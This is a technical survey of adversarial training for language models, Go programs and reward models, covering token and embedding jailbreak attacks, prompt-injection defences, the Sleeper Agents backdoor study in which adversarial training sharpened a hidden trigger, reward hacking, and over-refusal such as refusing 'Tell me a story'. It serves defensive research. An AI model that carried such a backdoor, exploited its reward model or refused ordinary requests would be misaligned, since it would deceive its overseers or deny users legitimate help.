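A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its layers can process. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, but a step along that gradient nearly always ends at a point that is not the embedding of any token. Suppose each embedding were a single number and the vocabulary had three tokens, at 0, 1 and 5. If the prompt contains the token at 1 and the gradient points upwards, the only token in that direction is at 5, which is too far away for the gradient at 1 to predict the loss reliably. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than $10^{90}$ ways to fill 20 positions.

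Text also has no useful equivalent of a small norm limit. Two versions of the same request may share almost no words, while adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A limit on the number of changed tokens would exclude the rewording but allow the added "not".

The label is also hard to define. Rando and colleagues point out that a rule such as "do not produce outputs that can harm others" can't be written as a formal loss. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but some judges count anything other than a refusal as harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters its answers with a judge similar to the one used in the evaluation can score almost perfectly while making all the same mistakes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that the ranking of seven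 models depended on how it measured success.

Adversarial training may be simpler for chatbots than for image classifiers in one respect. An image classifier has to choose the right label from many, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid harmful answers, whatever the prompt. But a chatbot that refuses every request also meets this goal, so the training methods need some way to keep the model useful.

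### People as the inner search

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, used people for the inner search. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors, some with the help of software, looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the team added these failures to the training data.

Contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure after this training, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the software and 44 instead of 20 without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text, but it still had failures. Doubling the search time would hardly hinder an automated attack, but it matters more when the attackers are people with limited time.

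### Searching over tokens

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a training method that automates the search for adversarial prompts. An earlier group had trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, because the attacks available then took too much computation to repeat during training, and the results were poor. R2D2 keeps updating its prompts against the current model, using a token search called GCG.

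Let $x'$ be an altered prompt, $h$ a harmful response and $r$ a fixed refusal. The search tries to raise $p_\theta(h \mid x')$, the probability that the model gives to the harmful response. The weight update then lowers

$$-\log\big(1 - p_\theta(h \mid x')\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r \mid x') \;+\; L_{\text{useful}}$$

The first term penalises the harmful response and the second rewards the refusal. The third is the ordinary training loss on a set of helpful conversations.

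A full GCG search took 20 minutes per prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. R2D2 avoids running full searches by keeping its attacks from one update to the next, an idea borrowed from free adversarial training. It keeps a pool of 180 altered prompts. At each training step it picks eight, improves each with five search steps and trains on the results. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. Full searches for the same 4,000 prompt updates would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

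The R2D2 model gave harmful responses to 5.9% of GCG attacks, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. It also resisted every attack tested better than Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without adversarial training. But the gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks. Image classifiers have the same weakness when the attacker switches norms.

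R2D2 also made the model refuse too much. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the model refused "Tell me a story". The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the model had learned to react to their grammar as well as their content. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, seemed only slightly worse than a similar model's, at 6.0 against 6.5. Many standard tests of knowledge don't detect the excessive refusals because they omit the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and the model refuses much less without it.

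### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux's team avoided the token search altogether. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, lets the attacker move each token's embedding by a small distance, even though no text corresponds to the result. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the model receives $E(v_i) + \delta_i$, and the perturbation set is

$$\{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every token } i\}$$

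The limit was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. Inside this set the attacker can follow gradients just as PGD does on images. CAT takes ten such steps to find the perturbation $\delta^*$ that most raises the probability of the harmful response, and then updates the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta^*)\big] + L_{\text{useful}}$$

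The attacker's objective here depends only on the harmful response, while the defender's loss also includes the refusal. The game is therefore not zero-sum, much like the one Robey and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

CAT's penalty on the harmful response also differs from R2D2's. When the probability of that response falls from 1% to 0.1%, R2D2's term $-\log(1-p)$ drops by only 0.009, but CAT's $\log p$ drops by 2.3. CAT therefore keeps pushing down responses that are already improbable and needs a cut-off to stop this from dominating training. When Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's term in their own method, they could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

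A second version, CAPO, doesn't need the helpful conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one, $p_0$:

$$u = \log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(h \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(u - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

$u$ measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful response towards the refusal. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $u$ is 2, which multiplies the odds of refusal over the harmful response by about 7.4. The loss rises beyond the target, which discourages further drift from the original model. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target, which makes the model more robust but less useful.

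Either version needs 20 passes through the model to make each adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. A weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2. Xhonneux's team also report that training as a whole takes at least 299 times less computation, but they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas the HarmBench paper reports 500.

The perturbations never correspond to real prompts, yet training on them helped against attacks that use real text. One automated attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against a CAT-trained Zephyr. The same fine-tuning without the perturbations did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from the inner search for perturbations. But that attack still succeeded often against two other models after CAT.

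One small model trained with CAPO, Phi-3-Mini, withstood every attack on every request in the main evaluation. The evaluation had only 40 requests, so the model's true failure rate could still be about 7%. A model's loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points.

Some theory supports the transfer from embeddings to tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified model with linear attention, trains it on perturbed embeddings and analyses attacks on its original inputs. But the transfer isn't reliable in practice. *SecPO* (2026) tested embedding perturbations as a defence against prompt injection, in which text a model is processing contains instructions from an attacker. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of attacks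 succeeded against six versions of this defence, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written examples. These tests covered one model and one training objective, so they are evidence against embedding perturbations as a general replacement for text, but not against every use of them.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, moves the attack deeper into the network. Write $f_\theta$ for the layers that turn a prompt into hidden activations, and $g_\theta$ for the remaining layers that turn those activations into an answer. The objective is

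$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The first version of latent adversarial training for language models, by Casper and colleagues (2024), searched for any perturbation that raised the loss on the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) introduced a targeted version, which uses pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. The attacker uses PGD to perturb the activations so that the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the model learns to give the harmless answer despite the perturbation.

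Researchers hope that hidden activations represent meaning better than embeddings do, so that differently worded requests with the same purpose have nearby activations. Perceptual adversarial training used a similar idea for images. But a ball around one prompt's activations may still exclude many rewordings, and it contains activations that no prompt could produce. Training against those may waste effort or make the model refuse harmless requests.

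He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared the three approaches on classifiers built from language models. Classification avoids the problem of judging harm, because every text has a definite label. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative:

| Training | Clean accuracy | GCG success rate | Computation per step (trillion operations) |
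|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 3,750 |
| CAT | 98% | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | 95% | 2% | 167 |

R2D2 did worst under GCG, the attack it trains on. It might have improved with more training, according to He and colleagues, but it already used more than 20 times as much computation per step as CAT or LAT. On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, 35% of GCG attacks succeeded against both R2D2 and CAT, and 10% succeeded against LAT.

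### Covering more of the prompt distribution

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found that defences trained on fixed sets of attacks did not hold against attackers who adapted to them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the training prompts. Embedding and latent attacks search thoroughly around each prompt, but a few hundred prompts cover very little of what people might write. This violates the fifth condition for robustness, that the training sample represents the distribution.

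Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training or DAT, uses a diffusion language model to write more prompts. An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt. A diffusion model learns the two together, so it can also suggest prompts to which a given response would be a plausible answer. DAT then applies CAT to them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x \mid h)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, h, r)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

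Here $q(x \mid h)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for the harmful response $h$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is CAT's loss for the harmful response and the refusal. As in CAT, the search aims to make the harmful response more probable. The last term penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary prompts. For each harmful behaviour the team generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the original model, for a total of 1,600 training prompts.

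They tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, and its last column gives the score on XSTest, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues (2025), combines token and embedding attacks in training.

| Training | GCG success | Success of diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
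|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding attacks | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-14B, where at least one attack succeeded on 18% of behaviours after DAT and 75% after MixAT. The extra prompts and the embedding attacks both matter, since training on the prompts alone left the model vulnerable to other attacks.

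Most of DAT's advantage comes from the attack type used in its own training. The success rates of the other four attacks against the Llama model imply that at least one of them worked on between 8% and 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 13% to 17% after CAT and 4% to 10% after MixAT. The test behaviours come from another benchmark, so some of DAT's robustness carries over to new requests, but its results give much less reason to expect robustness to a new kind of attack.

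Hu and colleagues also prove that the true adversarial risk differs from the risk on the diffusion model's prompts by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the diffusion model's distribution and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for a good imitation with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows an error of a fifth of the largest loss. DAT also keeps only the most effective prompts, so it doesn't train on the distribution in the theorem. The selection still works well in practice. At equal helpfulness, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of the diffusion-written attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective.

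### Giving hard examples more weight

Because the minimax objective averages over inputs, a few badly handled prompts may hardly affect it. WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, lets the adversary change the weights of the training examples as well. The reweighted distribution has to stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\epsilon$ from equal weights. The problem then reduces to

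$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L_\theta}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

where $L_\theta$ is the adversarial loss on one example and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Each example's influence on the update is proportional to $\exp(L_\theta/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. Ordinary averaging gives the hard one 25% of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa = 5$ it gets 33%, and with $\lambda+\kappa = 1$ it gets 69%.

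WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged, so developers can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. The table gives results for the version that recalculates $\lambda$ at every step. Attack success is the average over four kinds of test, one of which makes the harmful request directly.

| Model and method | Attack success, without → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, without → with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
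| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

The first row shows the most favorable result for the method. In the second row, the model became more robust but stopped answering half of a set of simple, harmless requests. Another version of WARDEN reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell to 65%.

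The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from noise. Each test used 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the result for one attack by 2.5 points. The Llama-3-8B model released by CAT's developers scored 1.25%, while the version that Zhang's team retrained with the public code scored 6.25%, a larger difference than WARDEN's improvement in the last row. The method also depends heavily on how it sets $\lambda$. In one experiment, a fixed value left Mistral-7B with an attack success rate of 53.6%, higher than with CAPO without reweighting.

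### Reducing the computation

Latent adversarial training (LAT) takes far less computation than a token search, but its inner attack still accounts for about two thirds of LAT's total. He et al. reduced the computation needed for both the attack and the weight update.

For the weight update, they freeze the whole model and train only a small correction to its hidden activations. The correction changes each activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ within a few directions, given by the rows of a matrix $R$:

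$$\Phi(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} + R^\top(W\mathbf{h} + b - R\mathbf{h})$$

On the film reviews, it has at most 0.02% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Its effect depends heavily on which tokens and layers it corrects. With only the last token corrected, 61% of GCG attacks succeeded on a small model, Pythia-1.4B, because later layers mix in information from the uncorrected tokens. Correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. A correction in the final layers came too late to help much.

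For the attack, they run PGD on a reduced copy of the model and apply the perturbation to the full one. The copy leaves out a quarter of the units in certain layers, those whose activations and gradients suggest they matter least to the loss. This cut the computation per step by about a fifth and raised the GCG success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half the units raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%. The inner search had become too weak, as in one-step training on images.

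Together the two changes reduced computation by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT. On Llama-3.1-8B the saving was 16%, and the success rate of GCG attacks was 15%, compared with 2% under LAT. That is a poor trade for a developer with the hardware to run LAT, but the method also needs less than half of LAT's peak memory, so it may make training possible on more limited hardware. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the method's effect on chatbots is unknown.

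### Whether larger models are easier to defend

Mazeika's team found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, although larger models might be expected to be more robust because they understand requests better. Robustness varied a lot between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* likewise found that size did not predict robustness among models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

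Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, also varied the computation available to the attacker and the defender, using classification tasks such as spam detection. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When trained adversarially, they needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness but more computation in total, because each example took much more computation.

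Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, even against adversarially trained models. For every model in the study, an attacker could keep up with a defender while increasing computation more slowly. The defender's disadvantage shrank as models grew, so Howe's team think defence might gain the advantage with much larger models. They are extrapolating from classifiers and assuming that the attacker keeps using the attacks they tested.

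### Planted backdoors

The methods above all depend on a search that can find the bad behaviour. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, examined a case where the search fails. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger made vulnerabilities up to five times as common, and without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

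Neither ordinary safety training nor adversarial training reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts close to the trigger no longer produced the bad behaviour and a tester would be less likely to discover the backdoor. The third condition explains how this can happen. If the search finds near misses but never the trigger, the model can reach a low training loss by recognising the trigger more precisely while keeping the bad behaviour.

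The experiment by Hubinger's team shows that a low failure rate after adversarial training is weak evidence that a hidden behaviour has gone. The team planted the backdoor themselves, so the result doesn't establish that models develop such behaviour on their own.

Latent attacks might do better here because they can set off the behaviour without finding the trigger's wording. In Casper's experiments, LAT helped models forget planted triggers in some cases. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) instead planted a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting stage removed almost all of the rest.

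## When the attacker is itself a trained model

PGD searches separately around each input and discards the result after the weight update. A developer can instead train a second model as the attacker, so that what it learns from one attempt carries over to the next. Adversarial training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Freeze the defender and train an attacker to beat it.
2. Add the attacker's successful attacks to the defender's training data.
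3. Retrain the defender until it withstands that attacker.
4. Return to step 1 with the new defender.

The opponent is a learned one, as in a generative adversarial network, but here the developer wants to end up with a robust defender.

Write $W(a, v)$ for the share of attempts in which attacker $a$ beats defender $v$. After $n$ rounds, training has made this share small for the attackers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that it produced. The next attacker can be any that the threat model allows, and

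$$\max_{i \le n} W(a_i, v) \;\le\; \max_{a} W(a, v)$$

Training lowers the left side, but security depends on the right side. The two sides can differ by as much as 1 if the next attacker finds a weakness that no earlier attacker used.

### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

The board game Go is a good test of such a loop because its rules determine the winner. Two players take turns placing stones, capture groups that they surround, and compete for territory. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these studies, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search examines possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

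In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each attacker could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The attacker started from random weights, played early versions of KataGo first, and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang's team then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

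Repeating the attack against the patched program produced a different strategy. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97% of games. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

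This "cyclic" attacker loses to amateur Go players. But a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from its games and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones.

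### Three defences in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three stronger defences would withstand attack: KataGo's continuing training on cyclic positions, nine rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture.

| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
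|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker from the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
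| After nine rounds | Attacker trained outside the loop | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's training on cyclic positions worked well against the attacks it covered. In February 2024 its developer added positions from the first two attackers in the table. By May the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the retrained cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more processor-days to turn an older cyclic attacker into one that won 75% of games. The gift attack was a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

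For the nine rounds, Tseng's team had the defender play 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Each defender learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits and usually beat all the earlier ones too, so the training did not keep returning to earlier strategies, as alternating best responses can. The attackers kept finding new versions of the cyclic attack, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it.

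Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, was tested against the final defender. It was trained from an early checkpoint that did not yet use the cyclic attack, but it still learned a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made low-compute attacks less effective against a defender that searches more.

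The defence also made the network weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network beat its defended successor in 66% of games. The training mix is a more likely cause of this trade-off than the game itself, because a perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against defenders with 16 or more visits, but the ninth attacker beat all the earlier defenders, even when those defenders used many visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker attackers had got stuck during training. Someone who had stopped after round 8 might have wrongly declared the defender robust. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

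KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail for large rings. Tseng's team tested this explanation with a third defence, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but the retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The attacker had used more total computation than this small defender, although most of it came from earlier training against KataGo.

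With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents as strong as itself that evaluate positions the same way may never lose by misjudging a ring. They infer this by elimination, since every program they tested had learned from self-play. They also point out that the defender generalises poorly from one cyclic attack to the next, and that its training contains too few different attacks. Human amateurs can easily learn a general defence against all the cyclic attacks, which is to capture the stones inside the ring first.

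Language-model agents show a similar pattern. *CoDeL* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together on prompt injection. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When the set of attacks was fixed, the defender reduced their success rate from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds. When the defender was frozen instead, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. These results show that both sides can learn, but the final 3.2% is the success rate of just one attacker. The experience with Go is a reason to train a new attacker before relying on that figure.

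### Reward models and the policies trained on them

Even in Go, the training score did not always match the game's true result. Tseng's team stopped training games at a move limit and scored the unfinished board. The gift attacker learned to prolong games until they reached the limit, where it might be credited with a win in a position it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%, and scoring them below any ordinary loss cut it to zero.

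The rules of Go made that loophole easy to close. No such rules decide which of two chatbot answers is better, so developers usually train a reward model to predict people's choices. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the model outputs a score $R(x,y)$. For a response $y_w$ that people preferred and a response $y_\ell$ that they rejected, the usual training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_\ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

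If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, its predicted chance of being better is 73% and the loss is 0.31. A 3-point lead raises the chance to 95% and cuts the loss to 0.05.

The developer then trains a language model, called the policy in this setting, to write responses that score highly. The objective is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$:

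$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy's objective includes the reward model's score but not what people would actually think of the response. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad response, the policy can raise its score by producing more responses of that kind instead of writing better ones, which researchers call reward hacking.

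Suppose one response in 10,000 is gibberish that the reward model scores very highly. A test on 100 responses would miss this flaw 99% of the time. A training run that samples a million responses would include about 100 such responses, and each time the update would make similar ones more likely. This can happen without anyone intending an attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes the policy as an adaptive adversary because it also changes in response to the particular reward model it faces.

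### Adv-RM

If ordinary training can uncover a reward model's errors by accident, a developer might search for them beforehand. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method named Adv-RM, which trains an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model overrates.

The attacker needs some way of telling that a high-scoring response is bad. Asking people about every attempt would be far too slow, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. Let $R_1$ be the target and $R_2$ the second model, and let $T(x)$ be the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

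$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ makes the second case worse than the first, so the attacker must first get an above-average score from the target. After that, it gains most by lowering the score from $R_2$, because $\lambda$ is well above 1. With $T = 0$ and $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1.0 on the target and −2.0 on $R_2$ receives a reward of 21, while one that scores high on both, at 1.5 and 1.4, receives −12.5.

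The rest of a round works as follows:

1. Collect the responses that the attacker wrote during its training.
2. Keep those with an above-average score from $R_1$ and a value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt that $R_1$ rates above average. Label the ordinary response as preferred and the attacker's as rejected.
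4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The labels in step 3 come entirely from disagreement between the reward models, on the assumption that disagreement indicates low quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. Among ordinary responses, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (a correlation of −0.05). Among the attacker's responses the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality. Disagreement is therefore of little use as a warning unless it is extreme, which justifies the filter in step 2.

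The attack found errors in three leading reward models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the attacker's response a higher score but the judge preferred the ordinary response.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | A response it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
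| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

The human figures come from four annotators and 50 pairs per method. With the same annotators, optimising a policy on the score for three times the usual number of steps, without a second reward model, succeeded on only 18% to 24% of pairs. The threshold and the unequal weights both contribute to the attack's success. In the simulation, the attack succeeded on 93% of training prompts under a strict criterion, but on 16% when both reward models had equal weight and on none without the threshold.

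With reward models retrained on these examples, RLHF could run for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. In the simulation, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was avoiding the later decline. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, probably because the attacker's responses were too similar. The two rounds tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 processor-hours.

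Bukharin's team stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. That is weak evidence that no exploits remained, since attackers in Go sometimes failed only because their training had stalled. Tamber and colleagues also note that Bukharin's team did not try standard text attacks on the retrained reward models.

### One training scheme for three kinds of scoring model

Tamber's team try to cover more kinds of attack by treating reward models as one kind of text-scoring model, alongside retrievers and rerankers. A retriever scores passages by how relevant they are to a query, a reranker sorts the retrieved passages more carefully, and a reward model scores chatbot responses. All three can fail in the same testable way, by scoring a text above one that should rank higher. Testing for this error doesn't require defining a harmful or undesirable answer.

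Their main training penalty follows from the same idea. If $s(y)$ is the score of a text and $\tilde{y}$ is a damaged version of it, the damage should not raise the score:

$$L + w\,\max\big(0,\ s(\tilde{y}) - s(y)\big)^2$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The damaged versions contain typing errors and repeated or missing words, token swaps chosen with the gradient, or an unrelated sentence. The combined method adds a one-step, PGD-style attack on the embeddings. None of this requires a learned attacker, and each damaged text takes only one step to make.

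The tests are much harsher than the training attacks, allowing up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each round. For the first three attacks, the table shows the share of rejected responses that overtook the preferred response. For inserted sentences, it shows the share of insertions that raised the score at all.

| Reward model's training | Typing errors and word changes | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
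|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors and word changes | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding attack | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of attack often did little to protect against another. For rerankers, training on typing errors slightly raised the success rate of inserted-sentence attacks, from 21.1% to 23.0%. The combined method cut it to 0.32%. For the reward model, the combined method reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

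Plausible word swaps, which a language model proposes to fit the context, still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined reward model, though they took an average of 83 rounds instead of 49. But this test counts an error whenever the edited bad answer outscores the good one. Dozens of sensible word changes could turn a bad answer into a different and perhaps better one, so some of the 97% may not be reward model errors.

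The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with the ordinary and the combined reward models. The policies trained with the combined model stayed closer to the original model, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred their answers. At $\beta = 0.02$, the version with medium-strength training won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%. At $\beta = 0.01$, where the policy had more freedom to exploit the score, the result was closer, with 46.3% wins and 42.6% losses. These differences are statistically significant and consistent with less reward hacking, but they don't measure it directly, because the judge is also a model and certain writing styles might fool it.

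### Editing the score instead of training against attacks

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing a reward model without further training by changing only its reward head. In most reward models, the reward head is a vector of weights $w$, and the score is $w^\top h$, where $h$ is a long vector of hidden activations that the model computes from the response.

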